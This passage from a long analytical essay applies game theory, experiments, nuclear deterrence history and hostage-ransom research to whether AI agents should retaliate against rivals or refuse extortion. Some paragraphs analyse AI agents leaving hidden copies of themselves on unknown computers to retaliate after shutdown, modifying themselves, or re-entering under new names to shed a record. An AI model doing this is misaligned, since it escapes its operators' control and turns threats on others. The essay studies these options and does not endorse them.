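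Noise can also erode a reputation. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for players whose actions others observe imperfectly. Once rivals are nearly sure that the agent retaliates, one ambiguous report hardly affects their opinion, so an ordinary agent can save 3 units by not retaliating against a seizure. It does this rarely, but over unlimited time the lapses add up and rivals learn that it is an ordinary agent. The agent may still have done well, because a player that discounts the future gets most of its value from the early encounters.

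Kreps and Wilson also analysed a case where both sides have a reputation to protect. The agent repeatedly faces the same rival, which may itself be stubborn, meaning that it would attack even if it were certain of a fight. An ordinary rival then has a reason to imitate a stubborn one, and each side tries to outlast the other.

In their version with many small encounters, the seizure game's payoffs give the agent the advantage if the probability that the rival is stubborn is less than *p*^0.6, where *p* is the probability that the agent is a committed retaliator. If both probabilities are 10 per cent, the limit is about 25 per cent, so the agent has the advantage. There is then about a 60 per cent chance that the rival gives up immediately. Otherwise the two fight until one gives in, and an ordinary agent gains nothing from the fight on average. Its average payoff overall is about 8.4, compared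 with the 10 it could expect if only its own type were in doubt.

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee can also fail if the rival lasts as long as the agent. Wolitzky explains that such a rival may fear the other player will treat it worse once it gives way. In the seizure game, the rival might keep seizing servers because it expects the agent to sabotage it even if it stops.

### Copies, updates and new names

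Reputation models usually track one player with one record of past behavior. A developer can run an AI agent as a thousand copies and retrain it every few weeks, so it is less obvious whose reputation is at stake.

If rivals know that the copies have the same weights, a punishment by one copy is evidence about all of them. Suppose the copies also share a goal. The copy that punishes loses 3 units, but if the punishment deters even one seizure from another copy that day, it saves that copy 4. The copies could therefore gain from punishing even with no patience. Copies that care only about their own tasks would each prefer to leave the punishing to the others, and a copy that will be deleted after this task has no later encounters in which to benefit.

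Updates shorten the life of a reputation. Suppose that before each encounter, an update leads rivals to disregard the agent's record with probability *u*. In the endless game where one punishment deters everyone, punishing is then worthwhile only if δ(1 − *u*) is at least 3/7. The agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.48 if *u* is 10 per cent, and 0.86 if *u* is 50 per cent. If *u* is above 57 per cent, even a perfectly patient agent would not punish. The calculation assumes that the agent cares as much about its successor's servers as its own, which it may not if the update also changes its goals.

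Occasional updates to an agent can also sustain its reputation. Wolitzky reports a 2012 model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which the long-lived player's type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn. Rivals can never be certain that they face an ordinary agent, because a committed one may have replaced it. If the chance of a redraw is 1 per cent per encounter and 1 per cent of redraws produce a committed retaliator, the agent can always do at least as well as one that rivals initially believe has a 0.01 per cent chance of being committed. By the counting argument above, that corresponds to at most 11 punishments before rivals keep away.

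An agent that can modify itself is harder to judge by its record, because it may since have removed whatever made it retaliate. It could also return under a new name to escape a record of letting others seize its resources. If many agents did this, rivals would assume that an unknown agent was probably passive, and a newcomer would have to punish several thieves before others expected it to retaliate.

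Reputation also depends on what rivals remember. An agent's record can't deter an AI system that starts every task with no knowledge of earlier ones, unless that system looks the record up. If newcomers see only recent history, a player may repeatedly build and lose a reputation. Wolitzky describes such a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, in which a player behaves well until its visible record is clean, exploits the resulting trust, and then starts again.

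### Do punishers gain in experiments?

Experiments with people measure the payoffs of punishing most directly, though states' reputations for resolve and language models' play in repeated games are also relevant. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 volunteers played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner.

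Cooperating meant giving up 1 unit so that the partner gained 2, or 3 in a second version. Defecting meant gaining 1 at the partner's expense. In some sessions, players could also give up 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. This punishment is slightly more efficient than the one in the seizure game, where the agent gives up 3 to make the rival lose 9.

The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of decisions in the first version and from 43 to 60 per cent in the second. But average payoffs didn't change significantly, and the people who punished most tended to earn least. Each additional punishment was associated with an average payoff 0.042 units lower per round in the first version and 0.029 lower in the second. In the first version, none of the five highest earners ever punished anyone.

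Punishing usually failed to restore cooperation, and some partners retaliated. In one six-round game, the two players finished with −20 and −14. The most successful players responded to defection by defecting themselves. Defecting also harmed the partner, but it immediately gained the defecting player 1 unit, so these players could retaliate without a sacrifice, which an agent in the seizure game cannot do.

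The experiment gives only limited evidence about reputation. Players met each new partner without knowing what that partner had done before, so punishers could deter only the person they had punished. Players also chose whether to punish, so the link between punishing and low earnings doesn't prove that one caused the other. Dreber and colleagues did check whether punishers had just been unlucky in their partners, and found that people who were more likely to punish a defection earned less.

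The length of the game may matter as well. Dreber and colleagues accepted that punishment might raise average payoffs in longer games, and Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* notes that earlier experiments which found punishment wasteful had lasted no more than ten rounds. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton later ran a 50-round experiment in which groups that could punish ended up earning more than groups that couldn't, because once members expected punishment, they cooperated and seldom had to be punished. That is how deterrence should work, but the whole group shared the benefit, including members who left the punishing to others.

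Dreber and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to punish for a different purpose, such as forcing others to submit and establishing dominance. The seizure game is closer to that situation than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent wants its rival to stay away and doesn't need the rival's cooperation. Their experiment shows that punishing is a poor way to get help from a partner, but it doesn't settle whether punishing is a good way to keep a thief out.

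## What deterrence between states shows

States have long threatened punishment to deter attackers. Nuclear deterrence is the hardest case because a large enough attack would leave the victim with no later encounters, and so no reputation to protect. The victim would retaliate only if it had some other reason to, or had set up a mechanism for retaliating beforehand.

### Retaliation that saves nobody

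A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the enemy's ability to respond. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with the weapons it has left. By then the victim has already lost what it was trying to protect, so a second strike would kill millions of people without saving anyone.

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said he would not have ordered a second strike even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. According to The American Prospect's *human button* (2008), he had to hide this during exercises to keep his job. James Callaghan, a former prime minister, said he would have retaliated. Soviet planners couldn't know whether the person making the decision would retaliate.

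Britain still keeps secret whether it would retaliate. Each new prime minister writes letters for the commanders of the country's missile submarines to open if an attack has wiped out the government. Forces News lists four instructions a letter can probably give: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

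This sort of doubt matters less when the punishment is enormous. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the victim doesn't retaliate and loses *L* if the victim does. The attacker should hold back if it thinks the probability of retaliation is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the seizure game, this threshold is 44 per cent, as before. If a nuclear counterattack would hurt the attacker a hundred times as much as a successful first strike would benefit it, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so a nuclear threat can deter even when it is probably a bluff.

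Soviet leaders seem to have feared nuclear war. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, describe a 1972 exercise at which Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When officers asked him to push a button, he trembled and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise. A 1968 study by the Soviet defence ministry had concluded that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

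### Chance, delegation and a machine

Governments have relied on more than doubt to deter each other. A leader can threaten a war that he would never order by taking steps in a crisis that make an unintended war more likely, such as putting missiles on high alert. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

Suppose two states dispute a province worth 30 units to its owner and 10 to the challenger, and a nuclear war would leave each state 1,000 units worse off. Neither would start a war over the province on purpose, but each might accept some risk of one. The challenger should give up once that risk passes 1 per cent, while the owner can tolerate up to 3 per cent. The owner can therefore win without any disposition to retaliate, because it cares more about the province.

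A leader can also give others the authority to launch. In *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, Burr (2001) published the orders with which President Eisenhower did this. Top American commanders could use nuclear weapons if there was no time or no way to reach the president and, for example, the Soviets launched missiles at the United States or suddenly attacked major American forces abroad, even with conventional weapons. The permission lasted only until the commanders could contact the president or a successor.

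Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and those commanders had to certify that they had shown the document to nobody else. The public did not learn that the instructions existed until the early 1980s. The instructions made a second strike possible after an attack on Washington, but Eisenhower was evidently not using them to advertise a commitment to retaliate.

The Soviet leadership rejected delegation, which Blair (2014) attributes to a political culture of centralised control. It built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", instead. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an early public account of how it worked:

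1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the country's missiles.
2. The station's instruments watch for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If both occur, the station transmits a launch order to special rockets.
4. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles launch without any action by local crews.

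On 13 November 1984, the Soviets tested the last steps. A rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

Accounts differ on how much human action Perimeter required. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers in a bunker had to launch the command rockets. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, told interviewers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system without anyone needing to push a button.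 He said the system was normally off and the military would activate it only in a crisis. But another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing them.

If officers in a bunker had to launch Perimeter's rockets, they would have faced the same choice as a British prime minister, with the same reasons not to retaliate. Perimeter would then have been closer to Eisenhower's delegation than to a machine that binds a state to retaliate by removing the choice.

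The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat its purpose. A character in the film *Dr. Strangelove* makes the same complaint about a similar machine. The journalist Nicholas Thompson gave three explanations in an interview carried by KPBS (2009). Soviet officials were so secretive that they didn't even tell their own arms negotiators about the system. The Americans might have found a way to disable or trick it if they had known about it. Thompson also argued that its builders mainly wanted to restrain their own leaders, who might have only ten minutes to respond to a radar warning that could turn out to be a flock of geese. Because retaliation was guaranteed, the leaders could wait to see whether the attack was real.

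The third explanation would give an agent a reason to prepare secret retaliation, since having it ready would reduce the pressure on it to strike first. But Soviet practice fits this explanation only partly. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch missiles as soon as it detected an attack. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. The Soviets evidently did not trust Perimeter enough to give up the option of launching on warning.

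### Experiments with automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. They expected it would, because a computer takes no account of how disastrous a launch would be unless someone has programmed it to. They ran three survey experiments in Britain with the same basic scenario. In 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

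In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if they detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. In the first experiment, they also stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this from the other two experiments because a real system might include an override. Members of the public each saw one version of the threat, while the much smaller group of members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

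The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the ordinary one:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
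| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported defying Putin.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have thought backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. On either explanation, automation affected them through a different mechanism from the one the theory describes.

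The experiments also assumed what premise 5 says an agent has to achieve, because every respondent read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest" and discuss how a government could convince anyone that it had such a system. It would be unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation helps in a crisis, governments also have a reason to pretend they have such a system.

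They think a claim of automation could still be believable from a leader who was losing a war or an autocrat who didn't trust his own officers. They also argue that the target doesn't have to be certain. That is plausible when the punishment is nuclear, but their experiments did not vary how certain respondents were. For smaller punishments, a modest gain in credibility will often not change the target's decision. In the seizure game, a rise of 12.3 points would deter only rivals that had previously put the chance of retaliation between about 32 and 44 per cent.

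In the scenario, Russia uses the threat to keep territory it has just seized, so a device that commits its owner to punish can evidently help an aggressor as well as a victim.

Governments have shown little public enthusiasm for automating nuclear retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law that calls for keeping a human in nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks describes a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation. Russia, the one state known to have built something close to an automatic system, has made no such public pledge, and other states' pledges are hard to verify. Still, several states with the technology and a strong motive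 to bind themselves say they would rather keep the option of backing down. This counts somewhat against the claim that capable agents in general would converge on irrevocable retaliation.

### Whether backing down invites further challenges

Most disputes between states are less extreme, and the states involved expect to deal with each other again. Governments often justify fighting over something minor by arguing that backing down would encourage future challengers, much as the reputation models predict. Political scientists disagree about whether backing down has this effect.

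In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises in the decade before the First World War. He argued that governments attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they like to its circumstances. If a rival backs down, they conclude that its position was weak that time, not that it lacks resolve. On this account, a state that gives way seldom loses its reputation for resolve among its adversaries.

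Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined how German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British leaders assessed Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. He argues that they considered whether the other side had the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to, and gave little weight to its past record.

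Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disputed this in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). In a statistical comparison, they found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that case studies of crises miss much of reputation's effect, because a good reputation should mostly prevent crises from starting.

This selection problem is serious. Suppose 100 rivals are tempted to attack a state that has always retaliated. Eighty stay away because of its record, and the other 20 attack after considering only the present balance of power. A historian who reads the archives of those 20 crises will find no attacker that cared about the state's record, even though the record prevented 80 attacks. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's method is better suited to finding such an effect, but their comparison is not an experiment, and states that back down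 may also be weaker in ways that invite challenges.

Peace can mislead in the opposite direction, because a rival that doesn't attack may never have intended to. Korobushin was convinced that nobody on the Soviet side was capable of starting a nuclear war, and other officials told the same interviewers that the Soviet Union had never intended to use nuclear weapons first. If they were right, the American threat may have had less to deter than Americans supposed, and the absence of a war between the superpowers may be weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than people who cite it often assume. Former officials have reasons to describe their own side as peaceful, though, and Brezhnev's reaction suggests that fear did play some part.

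### Nuclear threats as demands

States have had less success using nuclear threats to gain something. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) examined this using statistics and case studies. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise its findings as little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence, because offensive nuclear threats are so hard to believe. Sceptics of nuclear coercion point to the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India fought back.

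Compellence is harder than deterrence even without nuclear weapons. A government that gives in to a demand is publicly embarrassed, and what it gives up may make it less able to resist the next demand. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to change the situation. In the example of the disputed province, the owner could therefore tolerate three times as much risk as the challenger.

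Other scholars think that brinkmanship or a larger arsenal can make nuclear demands succeed. Selection complicates this record too, because a state that could get its way with a quiet hint would not need to threaten openly, so the known threats may be mostly those likely to fail. With that reservation, the history of states supports defensive retaliation more than extortion.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

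Most AI agents could not threaten anything comparable to a nuclear war. If the harm they can inflict is closer in size to what a rival stands to gain, a slight chance of retaliation won't deter the rival. Such agents would benefit more than a nuclear state from a firm disposition to retaliate, provided that rivals could see it. The success of nuclear deterrence is therefore weak evidence that smaller threats work.

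Mistaken retaliation also becomes more common as the number of actors grows. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, and each state can spend decades studying the others. A thousand AI agents would make 499,500 pairs. If every pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of retaliating by mistake, the nine states would average one mistake in nearly 280 years and the thousand agents about 50 a year. The agents' mistakes would probably do far less damage, but an agent committed to retaliating would get into many more needless fights than a state.

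AI agents might be better than states at proving that they would retaliate. A prime minister cannot prove what a sealed letter says, but an agent might prove that it would retaliate by showing rivals its code, if it could do so safely and they could interpret it. That would strengthen the case for the disposition.

An agent that can copy itself can acquire a secure second strike more easily than a state can. States hide missiles in submarines so that some will survive an attack. An agent could leave copies on computers its attacker doesn't know about, and they could retaliate after the original had shut down. However, if its copies survive, its work may too, so it has less to lose from the attack. The copies also have a future in which a reputation is useful, so they may retaliate to maintain one. Both considerations make a special disposition to retaliate less necessary.

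Agents have more reason to hold back from retaliating when events move fast, at least where information is poor. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to do. He judged the report a computer error and did not pass it to his superiors, who might have ordered retaliation. Software agents can attack and retaliate much faster than a person can intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but an agent that had destroyed the only copy of a rival's work could not undo the damage.

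A threat of retaliation does little to deter a side that can win outright by attacking first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning a race to build advanced AI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead large enough for complete world domination. But they warn that a country that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has an incentive to attack first, like Goldstein's declining powers, especially if the rival can't credibly commit to not dominating others. A disposition to retaliate would not supply that commitment, because a rising AI agent in the rival's position would need to convince others that it would show restraint.

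Preparations for retaliation can even make an attack more likely. Soviet generals noticed that American missile silos had little protection and were close together, and concluded that the missiles were for a first strike. Both superpowers wanted the option of attacking first if they detected preparations for an attack. Human operators who found that an AI system had hidden copies of itself and planned to sabotage its attackers could easily conclude that it was preparing to attack first.

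Finally, leaders of nuclear states live in the countries that a war would destroy, so their enemies can recognise that they have a stake in survival. In the early 1980s, Fidel Castro urged the Soviets to take a harder line with Washington and suggested that nuclear strikes might be an option. According to Burr and Savranskaya, he stopped after Soviet officials told him what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. AI agents that depend on the same data centres or power grid would have a comparable reason to limit a conflict. An agent with copies elsewhere, or one that would finish its task before the damage affected it, would lack that reason. Retaliating would do it little harm, so rivals could believe its threats even if it had no settled disposition to carry them out. But a rival in the same position would also have little to fear from punishment.

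## Refusing to yield to extortion

An AI agent with a policy of refusing to give in to threats turns down the demand, and accepts the loss if the threatener carries out the threat anyway. The agent doesn't need to be able to retaliate to do this, just as a state without missiles can't deter an attack by threatening to retaliate but can still turn down a demand.

### When refusal pays

Suppose a rival demands servers worth 4 units from an agent and will certainly destroy 12 units' worth if the agent refuses. Once threatened, the agent loses less by paying. But its policy also affects how many threats it receives. If 30 rivals would threaten an agent known to pay, that agent loses 120 units. If being known to refuse deters 20 of them, the agent loses 12 units to each of the other 10, which is also 120. Refusing is therefore the better policy if it deters more than two thirds of the threats.

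If the demand is *D* and the threatened loss is *L*, refusal has to prevent a share 1 − *D*/*L* of threats to do as well as yielding. In the version of the seizure game with a demand, the agent either gives up 4 or loses 7, so the share is 3/7, the same as for retaliation.

Rivals may not bother to carry out threats that have failed. If they carry out only half of these, the refuser in the first example expects to lose 6 per threat and has to prevent only a third of all threats. If they carry out fewer than a third, the agent should refuse even when it considers each threat on its own.

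The argument for refusing to pay is that it removes the rival's expected gain from making threats. Suppose the rival has bound itself to carry out its threat if the agent refuses. It gains 4 units if the agent pays and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of payment is above 20 per cent. The rival has nothing to gain by threatening an agent that never pays, but it must be at least 80 per cent sure of a refusal before it gives up. In the original game, a 44 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to protect the servers. Extortion is harder to discourage when the extortionist risks little. A rival that is only bluffing risks nothing and may threaten even an agent known to refuse, though its threats do no harm.

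### What decision theories say about paying

An agent that plans to refuse extortion, like one that threatens to retaliate, will prefer to back down when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She writes a program that will publish it, at a loss of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She can perfectly predict the agent's response, and runs the program only if the agent will pay.

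An agent that follows causal decision theory pays when it receives the blackmail letter, because nothing it does then can change the blackmailer's prediction. The blackmailer knows this, so she sends the letter. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes into account that she would have foreseen a refusal and not sent the letter. It therefore refuses to pay, and because she predicts this, the agent never receives a letter.

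Perfect prediction matters here. If the blackmailer instead predicts correctly with probability *r*, a refuser faces blackmail by mistake with probability 1 − *r* and loses *L*, while a payer faces it with probability *r* and loses *D*. Refusal is then better only if *r* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *D*). The table adds a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), in which a researcher threatens a stock-trading AI system with a virus that would crash the market.

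| Case | Demand | Threatened loss | Share of threats that refusal must prevent | Accuracy of prediction that makes refusal better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-trading system | $100 million | $150 million | 33% | 60% |
| Demand for servers | 4 | 12 | 67% | 75% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the blackmailer in the last case made one mistake in every hundred predictions, an agent that always refuses would lose an average of $10,000, and one that always pays would lose an average of $990. Even an updateless agent should then pay, unless paying would attract many more blackmailers.

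Miller and colleagues discuss "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a little and threatens astronomical harm that they almost certainly can't inflict. For example, a stranger might tell a paperclip maximiser that he controls an infinite universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him some resources. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do this could make complying look worthwhile. Anyone can make such a threat, so an agent that gave in would soon face many more. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could protect itself by ceasing to care about such improbable harms, or by coming to value revenge on the people who make these threats.

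A causal agent that expects blackmail can commit in advance to refusing, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that this doesn't always work. In their Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has a copy of the trading system's original code and uses it to predict whether the system will modify itself to refuse. The system still has time to do this, but if it reasons causally, it concludes that changing itself now can't affect what the researcher learns from the old copy. It therefore stays willing to pay, and the researcher deploys the virus. Soares and Fallenstein think the system might even pay a significant sum to avoid the modification. An AI agent could easily be in this position, because its developer, or someone who stole its weights, may have an early copy.

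DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that such cases will lead agents to abandon causal reasoning. If threateners can observe a commitment before they act, a causal agent also gains by making one. DiGiovanni argues that competition favours agents whose observers respond by treating them better, rather than agents that accept losses because of an influence they might have had but didn't. An updateless agent may also struggle to convince others that it is updateless, since taking new information into account works well in nearly every other kind of decision. Refusal could therefore be common among both causal and updateless agents, provided that they can show they will refuse before threateners act.

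### Threateners that refusal does not deter

The claim that threatening a refuser is pointless assumes that the threatener learns the agent's policy before deciding whether to threaten. DiGiovanni points out that the threatener can instead commit to a high demand first and expect the agent to adapt. A refuser ignores the threatener's commitments, so it can't rule out that the threatener has ignored its policy in the same way.

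*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers the extreme case of a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple or rigid that nobody can negotiate with it. The post argues that truly simple agents would have no power. It adds that intelligent agents could make themselves rigid, but others could avoid finding out until they had made commitments of their own.

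One commenter defended refusal on different grounds. Refusing a rock may not change what that rock does, but it makes becoming or building one less rewarding. The author then noticed that a refuser could possibly make an exception for rocks that had committed themselves without foreseeing that it would yield to them. This would spare the refuser some losses without encouraging anyone, because those rocks hadn't committed themselves in the hope that it would yield. But if refusers make this exception, a threatener can win by committing early without thinking. The author had given the original argument a 75 per cent chance of working, but three days later called the flaw potentially fatal.

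The commenter's defence is persuasive when the makers of rigid threateners learn from results. A criminal whose extortion programs never bring in money, for example, will probably stop releasing them. The defence is weaker when the maker has lost interest or never checks, because an agent that refuses the program then loses 12 units instead of 4 without deterring anyone.

A threatener with many targets may also punish a refuser to frighten the rest. In the example, the rival loses 1 unit by carrying out the threat and gains 4 if even one other target then pays. How well refusal protects an agent therefore depends partly on whether others refuse too. Some threateners enjoy the punishment itself, and a policy of refusal gives them no reason to leave the agent alone. In Schelling's terms, they are giving a warning rather than making a threat, because they would prefer to do the damage anyway.

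An agent may not know how many of its rivals are like this when it adopts its policy. Suppose it expects refusal to prevent 90 per cent of threats, but the true figure is 40 per cent. It then loses an average of 7.2 units for each rival that would have threatened a payer, compared with 4 if it had paid. An agent that learned from this would start to pay. But if rivals knew that it would give in after enough losses, they would have a reason to keep threatening it until it did. An agent that can't revise its policy doesn't give them that reason, but it also can't correct a policy based on a wrong estimate.

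### Telling extortion from a price

An agent that refuses to yield to extortion has to decide which proposals count as extortion. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could discourage blackmailers by publicly giving itself a strong aversion to yielding, but they find blackmail hard to define. In their example, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say how it differs from one that reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95.

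Extortion, as defined earlier, leaves the target worse off than if the threatener were absent. By this test the barista isn't extorting anyone, because without the barista there would be no latte. The test doesn't distinguish the other two cases. If neither agent could have had the money alone, a partner that takes $80 still leaves the other $20 better off, so neither demand is extortion. If the first agent could have kept the whole $100 in its partner's absence, both demands are extortion. People object to the $80 demand because it seems unfair, and an agent that refuses it for that reason needs a standard of fairness as well as a baseline. DiGiovanni argues that demanding a fair share and rejecting less is a full solution only if nearly all agents do the same.

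Even the simple baseline can be disputed. Suppose a company that rents servers to the agent doubles its price and says it will cut off access unless the agent pays. The company is making an offer if the baseline is what the agent would have had without the company, but a threat if the baseline is last month's terms. The agent may have turned down other suppliers because it expected the old price to last. If the two sides use different baselines, one may refuse on principle what the other considers ordinary business, which can lead to a conflict neither intended.

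If the definition of extortion is too broad, the agent will miss good deals. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, which a crude aversion to blackmail might prevent. Suppose that one proposal in five is extortion on the terms of the first example, and that refusal prevents 80 per cent of these threats. Refusing then cuts the agent's average loss per would-be extortionist from 4 units to 2.4, an average gain of 0.32 units per proposal. If an honest deal is worth 2 units to the agent, wrongly rejecting 20 per cent of honest deals cancels this gain. If only one proposal in twenty is extortion, wrongly rejecting about 4 per cent of honest deals cancels the gain.

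### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Governments that refuse to make concessions for hostages provide the longest-running test of threat refusal. The American policy dates from 1973, when the group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin, and they murdered the American ambassador and his deputy. Britain has a similar policy.

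The best evidence that refusal works comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which compared groups of countries that differed in how often kidnappers won concessions. Using a statistical model that detects changes in the rate of kidnapping, it found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had also found that past concessions led to more kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler described paying as "trading one for one", because a government that pays to free one hostage can expect terrorists to take roughly one more.

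If paying brings 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, refusing prevents 39 to 47 per cent of the kidnappings a payer would suffer. That would not be enough in the example with the servers. The countries also differed less in practice than their policies suggest. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that Brandt and colleagues recorded concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases with American hostages after 2001, and in 23.8 per cent of cases from the countries they classed as making concessions. Families, companies and other governments can pay for an American hostage even when the US government refuses.

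By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which counted 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States had the most, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. These totals aren't adjusted for how many citizens each country had in dangerous places or how much kidnappers hated its government. Sandler expects Americans to be the top target under any policy, and thinks terrorists would have taken many more if the United States had paid. Jenkins calls Brandt and colleagues' statistical findings robust but wants a closer look at other influences. For instance, al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa may have taken Europeans because they were easier to reach.

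Once kidnappers have a hostage, refusing to pay a ransom appears to make the outcome much worse for the hostage. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. The Islamic State group released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans died. Jenkins attributes part of this difference to the groups' intense hostility towards the United States.

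Together, the two findings suggest that refusing to pay can reduce kidnappings and still result in more hostages never being freed. If a country that refuses has 100 citizens kidnapped, the highest estimate implies that 187 would have been kidnapped had it paid. At the American release rate, 75 of the 100 would not be freed, compared with about 36 of the 187 at the European rate. This rough calculation leaves out what terrorists do with the ransoms, and it attributes to refusal deaths that hostility may have caused.

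Jenkins says some kidnappers may ignore the policy because they don't know about it. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in one database. Other kidnappers don't believe the policy, and they have had some reason to doubt it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, and the kidnappers took more people while they were releasing others.

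The third reason, which Jenkins thinks is the most important, is that many kidnappers don't care whether the government makes concessions. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and most of them seem to have been criminals who would take a ransom from anybody. Terrorists may want publicity, a human shield or an excuse for murder, or may kill one country's hostages to put pressure on another government. Uruguay's government made no concessions in the early 1970s, but kidnappings continued, many without any demand.

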